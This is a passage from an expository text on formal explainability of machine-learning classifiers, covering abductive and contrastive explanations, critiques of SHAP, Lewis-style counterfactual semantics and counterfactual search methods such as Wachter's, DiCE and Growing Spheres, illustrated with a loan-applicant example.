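One pass is enough because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. If we could not free gender while many other features were fixed, we cannot free it later when fewer are. Without this property, we might have to check every subset. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) uses the same property to simplify the definition of an AXp. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) credits the deletion method to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991) and notes that other algorithms for finding minimal sets would also work.

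With n features, the deletion method makes n solver calls for either kind of explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that another method finds a CXp in a number of calls that grows only logarithmically with n, whereas every known method for AXps may need a number proportional to n. Finding features that could change a decision can therefore take fewer solver calls than finding features that guarantee it.

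### Finding all of them

The duality also makes it possible to list every explanation. A solver proposes a set of features to fix that includes at least one feature from every CXp found so far and contains no AXp found so far. If fixing these features guarantees the decision, the set contains a new AXp; otherwise, the remaining features contain a new CXp. The search ends when no such set remains.

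For Alice, the solver might first propose fixing nothing, which leads to the CXp {ownership}. Its next proposal must include ownership, and proposing ownership alone would lead to the CXp {gender}. The third proposal must include both features, and this set is the AXp. The fourth call finds no sets left to propose. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) works through a case that also has one AXp and two CXps, and shows that the number of solver calls always equals the number of explanations plus one.

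The number of explanations for one decision can be large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees on six datasets and listed all the explanations for every instance. In a set of German credit records, each person had on average about 59 AXps and 67 CXps. All of them are correct, so a bank using such a model would still have to decide which to send.

The reach of exact methods depends mostly on how hard each solver question is. The questions are easy for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the outcome. The bank's rule is monotonic, so we can check that Alice's gender and tenancy guarantee her rejection by giving her the most favourable values for everything else and seeing that the bank still rejects her. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), several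 families of classifiers have polynomial-time methods for finding one AXp or CXp, while for others the problem is computationally hard. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, are a hard case. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a tutorial, proves that even deciding whether a random forest ever outputs a given class is NP-complete.

Solvers can often handle hard problems of moderate size. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed exact explanations for tree ensembles and neural networks on 21 datasets, usually within seconds. But their largest network had 1,121 trainable parameters, while large language models have billions.

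The methods have spread to new kinds of classifier more easily than to bigger ones. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, treat a rule about a sequence of events as a classifier that sorts event logs into those that obey the rule and those that break it. One of their rules requires a delivery robot to recharge immediately after its battery runs low. If a log ends with the battery low, that fact alone is an AXp for the violation, because the robot has no later moment in which to recharge. They tested the approach on real event logs.

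### Features with more than two values

When every feature has two values, Alice also learns from a CXp what to change each feature to, since there is only one alternative. This is no longer so when a feature has three values. Suppose the application form replaces "owner" with "housing", which can be rented, mortgaged or owned outright, and only outright ownership counts in the applicant's favour. Alice rents. Housing is still a CXp, because owning outright would get her the loan, but the bank would still reject her if she took out a mortgage.

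If Alice's employment, gender and address stay fixed, it is true that some change of housing leads to acceptance (written with ⟨X⟩), but false that every change does (written with [X]), because switching to a mortgage does not. The two claims would be equivalent if housing had only one alternative value. To be useful to Alice, the explanation therefore has to include the new value as well as the name of the feature. The solver supplies one in the instance it returns.

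Marques-Silva's tutorial contains a similar case, a list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin. The animal being classified has no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5. Length is a CXp because an otherwise identical animal with a length of 4 would not count as a dolphin, although one with a length of 3 would.

AXps have a related weakness, because they fix each feature they include at a single value even when other values would guarantee the same decision. Alice's AXp is now "not male, and housing is rented", but "not male, and housing is not owned outright" would also guarantee the rejection and would cover more people. With a numerical feature such as income, the AXp would specify her exact income, although any income below some threshold might have the same effect. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey by the same author, cites work on "inflated" explanations,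 which replace each single value with a range or set of values that preserves the guarantee.

The proof of the duality uses only whether instances agree or differ on a feature, so the duality holds for features with any number of values, including housing and income. It relates sets of features, but does not identify which new values would change the decision.

### CXps and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier changes its decision. Security researchers look for such inputs to expose weaknesses, and they call a classifier robust around an instance if there are none within a chosen distance. If we measure distance by the number of altered features (the Hamming distance), an adversarial example and a CXp are nearly the same thing. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, show that some set of k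 features can change the decision if and only if there is an adversarial example within distance k. The size of the smallest CXp is therefore the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is one for Alice.

Tools built to test robustness can therefore also answer the solver questions in the deletion method. They often use other measures of distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and the definitions allow these too. A distance-restricted AXp guarantees the decision only for instances within a chosen distance of the actual one, and the duality still holds. If no instance within that distance gets a different decision, the AXp is empty, because no features need to be fixed to guarantee the decision.

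Such an alteration can be an explanation or an attack, depending on how people use it. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real images of handwritten digits from fakes that a neural network had generated. For one real image of a 6, they found many CXps consisting of a single pixel near the edge. An attacker could change any one of these pixels to make the classifier label the real image as fake. But the pixels also helped explain how the classifier recognized fakes. It had learned to use a defect in the generating network, which sometimes left grey pixels at the edges of its images, where real images rarely have them.

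### Are the guarantees too long, and do they cover too much?

People often complain that AXps are too large to understand. In the 2026 experiments, the median AXp had eight features for tree ensembles and fifteen for neural networks, whereas the typical CXp had one. The duality partly explains this gap, since an AXp has to include every feature that could change the decision on its own.

AXps can be long, but the obvious alternatives can be even longer. Many people regard decision trees as self-explanatory because they can read off the tests that led to a decision. In a tree from Marques-Silva's tutorial that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, the path for one board tests five squares, but two of them are enough to guarantee the result. The AXp lists only those two, so it is shorter than the path and just as reliable.

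If even the AXp is too long, one can weaken the guarantee. Probabilistic AXps require only that the decision stays the same with high probability when the other features vary, which can allow a shorter list, but that list may fail for the applicant reading it. Giving people CXps instead keeps the explanation exact, but it tells them which features could change the decision rather than which ones guarantee it. If a decision depends on fifteen features, no short list can guarantee it, and the length of the AXp is then a fact about the model that a regulator may want to know.

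The other objection is to the word "guarantee", because an AXp covers every possible combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no applicant will ever have. Excluding these might give a shorter list that is just as good in practice. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three policies: allow every combination, allow only those that satisfy stated constraints, or allow only those that are likely under some distribution, which usually has to be estimated from data. Exact tools generally follow the first policy.

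The defence of that policy is that it errs in a safe direction for AXps. A guarantee that holds for every combination also holds for the ones that occur, so at worst the list includes unnecessary features. But a CXp describes a change that nobody could make if the only instance showing that the decision could change is impossible. Constraints can exclude such instances when people know what is impossible.

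Considering only the instances in a dataset makes the checks fast, even for complex models. Létoffé and colleagues define AXps and CXps for this case by replacing "every instance" with "every instance in the sample". The resulting explanations are exact for the sample, but how well they hold for future applicants depends on how well the sample represents them. Suppose none of the women in the records of Alice's bank owned property. The bank rejected all of them, so "not male" would by itself be an AXp for Alice, and ownership would not be a CXp. Carol's application would then be a counterexample to that supposed guarantee.

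### The case against SHAP

Many practitioners use a tool called SHAP instead of AXps or CXps. SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output, based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose we reveal the instance's feature values one at a time and, after each step, average the model's output over all instances that match the values revealed so far. A feature's score is the change in this average when we reveal that feature, averaged over all possible orders.

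Létoffé and colleagues argue that the scores can be badly misleading. One of their examples, small enough to check by hand, is a model with two features, each 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the instance to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

As long as feature 1 keeps its value, the output is 1, so feature 1 is the only AXp and the only CXp, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. If we reveal feature 1 first, the average rises by 0.25, to 1. If we reveal feature 2 first, the average rises to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25, to 1. Feature 1's two changes cancel, so its score is zero, while feature 2's score is 0.25. Anyone who used these scores to judge which feature the output depends on would wrongly choose feature 2.

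The proposed correction keeps the Shapley calculation but replaces the average output with a simpler quantity, which is 1 if the revealed features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. Alice's gender and ownership then each score one half, and her employment and address score zero. In general, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues compared rankings from the two methods on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a simple dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their comparison is less decisive than this suggests, because the corrected scores also came from samples rather than from exact guarantees. Ignatiev and colleagues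 had earlier found some agreement on digit images. On average, about 40 per cent of the pixels that SHAP ranked highest also appeared in small CXps. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 7 per cent, because those CXps covered about 7 per cent of the image.

The example with two features shows that a SHAP score of zero is no evidence that a feature could not have changed the output. But a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature may not always be a mistake. If all sixteen applications to Alice's bank are equally likely and acceptance counts as 1, her employment gets a SHAP score of about +0.21, although it is irrelevant to her rejection. The score reflects how having a job raises an applicant's average chance of a loan, which Alice might like to know, but it does not show what guaranteed her rejection or what could have changed it.

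## When is a counterfactual about a classifier true?

A CXp is a set of features, but a bank would explain its decision to Alice in a sentence, such as "if you had owned your home, we would have accepted you". The truth of this counterfactual conditional depends on more than whether its two parts are true. Alice does not own a home, lives in the centre and did not get a loan, so both parts are false in "if she had owned a home, the bank would have accepted her" and in "if she had lived outside the centre, the bank would have accepted her". Yet the first conditional is true and the second is false.

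A counterfactual can be true even if its second part fails in some possible situations where its first part holds. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, nobody struck a match, and it seems true that the match would have lit if somebody had, even though somebody could have struck it in a room without oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that Goodman saw that such statements take background facts for granted and that it is hard to say which ones. We cannot keep every actual fact except that nobody struck the match, because one of those facts is that the match did not light.

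### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) solved this problem using similarity between possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On their account, "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true if B holds in the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. The closest worlds where somebody strikes the match contain oxygen, because the actual world does, so the match lights.

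Adding to the if-clause can therefore turn a true counterfactual into a false one. Suppose a runner lost a race but would have won if she had been an Olympic athlete. She would not have won if she had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, but she would have won if she had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing against snails. Each addition excludes the worlds that settled the previous statement, so we have to consider worlds less like the actual one. Some philosophers and linguists still defend the strict account, replying that each sentence in the series changes which possibilities the speakers are considering.

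Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about ties. Stalnaker assumed that a single world is always closest. If nobody flipped a fair coin, on his view either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close and required B to hold in all of them. On his view both statements are false, although "it would have landed heads or tails" is true. Lewis also thought there might be no closest world, only an endless series of ever closer ones. Such a series cannot occur with a classifier that has finitely many features, but ties are common.

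### Counting shared features

Liu and Lorini treat instances as worlds and measure similarity by counting the features on which two instances agree. The closest instances are therefore those at the smallest Hamming distance. They write φ ⇒ ψ for the counterfactual, which has the following truth condition:

φ ⇒ ψ is true at an instance s if and only if ψ is true at every closest φ-instance, meaning every instance that agrees with s on as many features as any instance where φ is true.

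The table applies this to Alice.

| If Alice were… | Closest instances | Features changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | Bob, an employed man who rents in the centre | 1 | accepted |
| male and unemployed | an unemployed man who rents in the centre | 2 | rejected |
| male or an owner | Bob, and Carol, an employed woman who owns in the centre | 1 | both accepted |
| male and an owner | an employed man who owns in the centre | 2 | accepted |

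"If Alice were male, the bank would accept her" is true, but "if Alice were male and unemployed, the bank would accept her" is false. The same rows show that counterfactuals cannot always be chained. If Alice were an unemployed man, she would be a man, and if she were a man, the bank would accept her, but it does not follow that the bank would accept her if she were an unemployed man.

The *ceteris paribus* formula [employed, owner, centre] (male → accepted) gives the right answer for the first row but not for the second. If we add "and not employed" to its if-clause, the formula stays true because the brackets still fix her as employed, so no instance they allow satisfies the new clause. The counterfactual avoids this problem because it keeps her employment fixed only when the if-clause allows it.

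Liu and Lorini define ⇒ in terms of [X], so they need no new operator. In their definition, k is the largest number of features that can keep their actual values while φ is true. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true if and only if [Y](φ → ψ) is true for every set Y of k features. For "Alice is male", k is three, because her employment, ownership and address can all stay the same. Every other set of three features includes gender, and fixing gender leaves no male instances to check. With finitely many features, ⇒ satisfies all the conditions of VC, Lewis's standard logic of counterfactuals.

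The conditional can also extend a classifier that sometimes abstains. Liu and Lorini define its approximate decision for an undecided instance as the decision it would have made if it had made one. Suppose a new bank has decided only two applications. It accepted Bob and rejected an unemployed woman who rents in the centre. Both differ from Alice in one feature, so the bank has no approximate decision about her. If it had decided only Bob's case, its approximate decision would be to accept her. This method is a simple form of nearest-neighbour classification, a standard technique that gives a new case the label of the most similar known cases.

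### "Male or owner"

We can also start from the decision and ask which instances are closest to Alice among those the bank accepts. Four instances differ from her in one feature. The bank rejects the one without a job and the one with an address outside the centre, and it accepts Bob and Carol. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues join the descriptions of all such closest instances with "or" and call the result a closest-world, or disjunctive, counterfactual explanation. For Alice it is

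(employed, male, not an owner, centre) or (employed, not male, an owner, centre)

We can shorten this to "male or owner" because Bob and Carol are also the closest instances that satisfy the shorter phrase. As Liu and Lorini put it, the bank would have accepted Alice if she had been male or an owner.

The explanation "male or owner" guarantees acceptance only at the closest instances. For example, an unemployed man satisfies it, but the bank rejects him. By contrast, "not male and not an owner" guarantees rejection for everyone it describes.

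Feature counting also answers the backward question of what would have been different about Alice if the bank had accepted her. She would have been a man or an owner but not both, and she would still have had her job and her address. Neither "she would have been a man" nor "she would have been an owner" is true, because Bob and Carol are equally close to her. On Stalnaker's version, we would have to choose between Bob and Carol, and nothing about the classifier favours either one.

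A counterfactual with "or" in its if-clause can be misleading when the alternatives are not equally close. In the encyclopedia's example, Spain wanted to stay out of the Second World War but preferred the Axis to the Allies. "If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis" is then true, but nobody would infer that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. Similarly, "The bank would accept Alice if she were an owner or an unemployed man" is true on the feature-counting account. Carol is closer than any unemployed man, so the second alternative does not affect whether the counterfactual is true. Closest-world explanations avoid this problem because all their alternatives are equally close, so each one would change the decision. Listing them all can take a lot of computation when a classifier has many features.

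Because a closest-world explanation is restricted to one distance, it can omit CXps. For example, an employed man who owns property has two CXps for his acceptance: employment alone, and gender together with ownership. The closest-world explanation includes only the first, stating that the bank would have rejected him if he had been unemployed. The bank would also have rejected him if he had been neither male nor an owner, but that takes two changes instead of one.

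### From CXps to counterfactuals

Liu and Lorini prove that every CXp gives a true counterfactual when features have two values. Suppose Y is a CXp for an instance s. Then some instance s′ agrees with s outside Y and receives a different decision. It must differ from s on every feature in Y, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough to change the decision. Among the instances that differ from s on every feature in Y, only s′ matches s on all other features, so it is the single closest to s. Since s′ receives a different decision, the counterfactual "if every feature in Y had its other value, the decision would be different" is true.

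The converse fails. Liu and Lorini's counterexample is a classifier with two features, p and q, that outputs 0 when both are true and 1 otherwise. At the instance where both are true, the counterfactual "if both were false, the output would be 1" is true. But p and q together are not a CXp, because changing either one alone would change the output.

Alice's case has the same structure. The bank would accept her if she were a man who owned property, but gender and ownership together are not a CXp for her. A CXp thus requires a true counterfactual in which every change is necessary. Lipton's Difference Condition lacked this second requirement when fact and foil differed in several ways. A true counterfactual fails to give a CXp only when it includes unnecessary changes. If changing all the features in Y would alter the decision, then some minimal part of Y is enough to alter it, and that part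 is a CXp.

When Y contains a single feature, no change in it can be unnecessary, so Y is a CXp exactly when it gives a true counterfactual. For example, ownership is a CXp for Alice because the bank would have accepted her if she had owned property.

The proof relies on each feature having only two possible values. On the form with three kinds of housing, housing is a CXp for Alice, but "if Alice did not rent, the bank would accept her" is false. Having a mortgage is as close to her actual situation as owning outright, and with a mortgage the bank would still reject her.

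### Counting only some features

Similarity can also be judged only by agreement on a chosen set X of features, in which case the counterfactual is written φ ⇒_X ψ. This is unavoidable when there are infinitely many features, because X has to be finite. But another world can then be as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, which violates strong centering, a principle Lewis accepted.

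Alice has a job and the bank rejected her, so both parts of the statement "if Alice had a job, the bank would reject her" are true. Whether the whole statement is true depends on which features count towards closeness. If all four count, Alice's own instance is the only closest one, and the statement is true. If only employment counts, all eight employed instances are equally close to her. The bank accepts one of them, Bob, so the statement is false.

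The actual instance is still among the closest instances, a condition Lewis called weak centering. We can therefore still infer B from A and "if A, then B", but we can no longer infer "if A, then B" from "A and B". A feature left out of X can vary freely, so anyone who wants the other features to stay the same has to include them in X.

### Nixon's button

The philosopher Kit Fine objected to Lewis's theory in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where a tiny malfunction, or "miracle", stops the missile is much more like ours than a world devastated by war, so judging the counterfactual by similarity seems to make it false.

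Lewis replied in 1979 that overall resemblance is the wrong kind of similarity. He gave first priority to avoiding large violations of natural law, then to maximising the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly, then to avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The world with the malfunction is only approximately like ours after the button is pressed, and it needs a small extra violation of law, so the world with the war is closer. However, Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of cases like one in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but only if we keep the result of the toss, and his ranking gives little weight to particular facts of that sort.

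Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, keep Fine's similarity ordering and add an explicit list of statements whose truth values are held fixed. Their formula [φ, Γ]ψ is true if ψ holds at the closest φ-worlds among those that agree with the actual world on every statement in the list Γ. If Γ contains only "a miracle prevents the launch", which is false in the actual world, this excludes the worlds where a malfunction prevents the launch. The closest remaining world where Nixon presses the button is one with a nuclear war, which matches intuition.

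The choice of which facts to hold equal matters. Von Wright's rule for preferences was to hold equal everything the statement does not mention, which here includes the fact that no missile was launched. But in every world of Fine's model where Nixon presses the button, there is either a launch or a malfunction. If we hold equal both the absence of a launch and the absence of a malfunction, no world remains to check, so "there would have been a holocaust" and "there would have been no holocaust" are both vacuously true. Lewis had noticed the same difficulty with "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". If everything else stayed the same, tailless kangaroos would still leave tail tracks in the sand.

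Girard and Triplett consider two ways of relaxing a list that no world can satisfy in full. The first ranks worlds by how many items they keep. The second ranks world A above world B only if A keeps every item that B keeps and at least one more. Both use the original similarity ordering to break ties. *Prioritised ceteris paribus logic for counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2018) adds priorities among the items, so that the worlds selected are those that agree best on the most important items. For example, if the absence of miracles has priority over the absence of a launch, the world with the war is again closer.

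In *A significance-based account of ceteris paribus counterfactuals*, Delkos and Girlando (2026) object to counting items. In their version of the story, two small technical errors together prevent the launch. The list contains the absence of each error and the absence of a launch. The world with the errors violates two items and the world with the war violates one, so counting favours the world with the war.

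Their alternative uses the original ordering of worlds to give each change a weight, which is greater if the change occurs only in worlds far from ours. We then compare two worlds by their heaviest departures from the list. The launch outweighs both errors, so the closest world is one where the errors occur and there is no war. Delkos and Girlando consider this the right answer when the list includes the absence of a launch. The table compares the methods on this list.

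| How to treat the list | One malfunction | Two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every item must hold | war and no war both vacuously true | war and no war both vacuously true |
| Keep the most items | no war | war |
| Prefer a world only if it keeps everything the other does and more | neither follows | neither follows |
| Compare the heaviest departures | no war | no war |

These difficulties don't usually arise for classifiers, because changing one field of a form does not cause changes in the others. If the model contains every combination of values, we can always hold equal the features that the if-clause doesn't mention. The strict list and feature counting then give the same result whenever the if-clause specifies values for particular features.

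The strict list and feature counting can disagree when some combinations of features are missing, as in the earlier example, where every flat in the city centre is for rent only. Under the strict list, there is then no owner to compare with Alice, so any claim about what the bank would decide if she were an owner is vacuously true. Feature counting allows her address to differ. The closest owner is then an employed woman outside the centre, whom the bank accepts, so "if Alice owned property, the bank would accept her" is non-vacuously true.

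But ownership is not a CXp in this model, because no remaining instance differs from Alice in ownership alone. The equivalence for single features therefore needs a model that includes such instances. Liu and Lorini state it for all classifier models with finitely many features, but their proof assumes that an instance differing only in the relevant feature exists.

### Is counting features arbitrary?

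The two columns of the Nixon table describe nearly the same scenario, but counting gives opposite answers because one column describes the failure as two events. Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose the bank replaces its question about owning property with two: whether the applicant's name is on a title deed, and whether they pay property tax. Every real owner answers yes to both, and every tenant answers no to both. The new classifier requires two yeses where the old one required ownership, so it makes the same decision about every real applicant.

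Carol now differs from Alice in two features, while Bob still differs in one. This makes Bob the only closest accepted instance, so the closest-world explanation shrinks from "male or owner" to "male". It no longer mentions ownership, which Alice could change more easily than her gender. Asking about gender twice instead, for example as sex and as a title such as Mr or Ms, would reduce the explanation to "owner". A bank could therefore keep gender out of its explanations without changing how it treats anyone.

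The objection does not affect every counterfactual. The bank would still accept Alice if she had a deed and paid property tax. When an if-clause specifies values for particular features and no combinations of values are missing, any measure on which extra changes increase the distance selects the same closest instance, the one with exactly those changes. The contrast between "male" and "male and unemployed" and the proof about CXps therefore do not depend on counting changes. Counting matters when there are several ways to make the if-clause true, as with "male or an owner" or "if the bank had accepted her".

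In those cases one could compare the sets of changes instead of counting them, an option Liu and Lorini mention but leave for later. One instance is then closer than another if its changes are only some of the other's. Bob's change is not one of Carol's two, so both instances are closest and "male or owner" returns. With yes-or-no features, the closest instances with a different decision then correspond exactly to the CXps, whatever their size.

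Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use this kind of similarity to specify when a system is explainable. In their example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses a preferred job field and gender, and applicants who match both get an offer. One requirement is that every applicant who gets no offer must know some values of their own attributes that might have got them one. The system meets this requirement if applicants can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, but not if the preferences stay hidden.

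Comparing sets has disadvantages too. It favours one change over five only if the one is among the five, so the explanations can be very long. The German credit model discussed earlier had an average of 67 CXps per person, and all of them would appear. Comparing sets also leaves many pairs of instances incomparable, whereas Lewis's theory requires a ranking of all worlds. This is less serious, since Lewis showed that dropping the requirement gives a theory equivalent to one that the linguist Angelika Kratzer had developed.

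Another response is to weight the features. If the deed and the tax each count for half, Bob and Carol tie again. But someone has to choose the weights, and philosophers have not agreed on any for similarity in general. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* presents several counterexamples to Lewis's ranking. Michael Morreau has used a theorem about the impossibility of fair voting systems to argue that there may be no satisfactory way to combine different respects of similarity into one. Explanation tools use many distance measures, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that the choice can affect which explanation a person gets.

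The weights that Delkos and Girlando derive from the ordering of worlds do not help here either. If the model is complete and we start by counting features, then at any given distance from Alice, as many instances have a changed gender as a changed address. Every feature therefore receives the same weight, and their method reduces to counting. *A Logic of Stability* (2025) also assigns degrees of similarity, but under its measure two instances at distance 1 from Alice would have to be within distance 1 of each other, and Bob and Carol are at distance 2 from each other.

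Lewis did not think a theory of counterfactuals should remove this kind of freedom. Counterfactuals are vague, and he wanted similarity to be vague in the same way. A classifier's designer can be more precise by stating the features and the similarity measure, and anyone with access to the classifier can then check the counterfactual. The choice of features and measure affects which accepted instances count as closest to Alice, but not which instances the bank accepts.

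Even comparing sets of changes depends on how the form describes people. Suppose a form asks married applicants whether their spouse is the same sex. If we change only the gender of a woman married to a man, we get a man married to a woman. If the form asks for the spouse's gender instead, the same change gives a man married to a man. All the other answers stay the same in both cases, but a classifier could accept one man and reject the other.

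## How are counterfactual explanations computed?

Bob's and Carol's applications are the closest accepted ones to Alice's, as the table shows. When a model is too large for a table, a program has to search. Most programs look for a counterfactual point, a single nearby instance that receives a different decision. A point is often quick to find, but it doesn't guarantee the decision for any other instance, even one that differs from it in a single detail. Exact methods analyze the classifier's internal structure and can guarantee the decision for a whole group of instances.

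### Adjusting the input

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs on known cases come close to the right answers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, reversed the roles. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the instance x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

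Here x is the actual instance, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score we want. The first term penalises any gap between the two scores, and the second penalises distance from the actual instance. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is small, leaving the input unchanged minimises the sum, so in practice Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the score is close enough to the target.

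Their distance adds up the changes to the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

To find the MAD of income, we take the median income in the data, compute how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those differences. A change in income then counts as large only if it is large compared with how much people's incomes usually differ.

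Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding 0.01 for every £1,000 of income and 0.025 for every year in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 0.35. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and three years for time in the job, one MAD of extra income adds 0.1 to her score and one MAD of extra time adds 0.075. Closing the gap through income takes a smaller change, measured in MADs, so the best x′ changes only her income.

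| λ | Income in x′ | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 or less | £30,000 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 50 | £35,000 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | £40,000 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | £44,500 | 2 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | £44,950 | 2 | 0.4995 |

The income approaches £45,000, which gives the explanation "if you had earned £45,000, the lender would have approved you". But the score falls slightly short of the target for any finite λ, so the program has to check the final point against the model.

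The answer depends heavily on how distance is measured. Staying in the job for six more years would also close the gap, but at a distance of two MADs, compared with one and a half for earning £15,000 more. If we had skipped the scaling and counted £1,000 and one year as equal units, six years would have been the smaller change. If we had kept the scaling but squared each change before adding, the answer would have been about £9,600 more income and two more years in the job, because squaring penalises one big change more than two moderate ones.

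Wachter and colleagues observed the same effects in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average predicted grade. The table shows their answers for a white student whose predicted grade was below average.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
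|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled distance gives a one-point change in grade average the same weight as a one-point change in exam score, so it leads to a grade average far outside the normal range. Only the last distance leaves the grade average unchanged.

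This method handles yes-or-no features badly. The network coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. All of Alice's features are yes-or-no, so the same remedy would mean trying all sixteen instances. The scaling also fails, because it divides by the MAD, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless the data split exactly in half.

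The lender's model is linear, so we can find the answer by hand. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, ranks linear models as the easiest case and deep neural networks and large tree ensembles as the hardest. In a neural network, the search can settle on a point that is better than those around it but worse than one elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, though they cannot tell whether a better one exists. They offer the other results as alternative explanations.

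### DiCE and Growing Spheres

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built DiCE, a tool that searches for several points together so that people can choose the change that suits them. It minimises the average penalty for wrong scores plus half the average distance from the original input, minus a measure of diversity. This measure is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two points). For two points at distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the points are identical, 0.75 at distance 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart.

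DiCE also uses a different penalty for wrong scores, which drops to zero once the model gives the desired class a probability of about 73 per cent. With a squared penalty and a target score of 1, the search keeps changing the input after the decision has changed, so the recommended change is larger than the person needs. Finally, DiCE returns numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed.

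In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's points received the desired decision, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. On a dataset about bail, more than half of the ten points found by restarting a single-point search from random positions were duplicates or did not change the decision. DiCE's points lay further from the original instance because they were chosen to be diverse.

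Both DiCE's loss and the Wachter loss are normally minimised by following gradients, which requires a model whose score responds smoothly to its inputs. A decision tree's score is constant almost everywhere and jumps at a few thresholds, so there is no slope to follow. An outsider who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot compute a slope either. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for this situation. It works in four steps:

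1. Generate random points within a small radius of the actual instance and submit them to the classifier.
2. If any of them gets a different decision, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
3. Search one thin shell after another, moving outwards, until a point gets a different decision. Keep the closest such point.
4. Restore the point's features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, until a restoration would undo the new decision.

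The last step is necessary because a random step changes every feature at once. Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that uses 58 features to predict whether a news article will be widely shared. For one article that the classifier predicted would be unpopular, the final point differed in only two features. The article would have needed more popular keywords and links to more popular articles. Nine or fewer changes were enough for 80 per cent of nearly 12,000 articles.

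Step 4 resembles the deletion method for finding a CXp, but it stops at the first restoration that fails, whereas the deletion method continues with the remaining features. Step 4 also tests only the values in one point, while a solver covers every value the changed features could take. Growing Spheres can therefore return unnecessary changes.

### Handing the search to a solver

Unnecessary changes can burden the person who receives the advice. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which approximate methods recommended changes more than ten times larger than the smallest sufficient one. The same program can also give one applicant nearly the best advice and another much more demanding advice. An exact solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

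Tree ensembles suit such solvers because only a finite number of cases matter. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, describes a model that identifies iris species. Its trees compare petal length with the thresholds 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85. These divide the possible lengths into five intervals, and the model treats all lengths within an interval alike.

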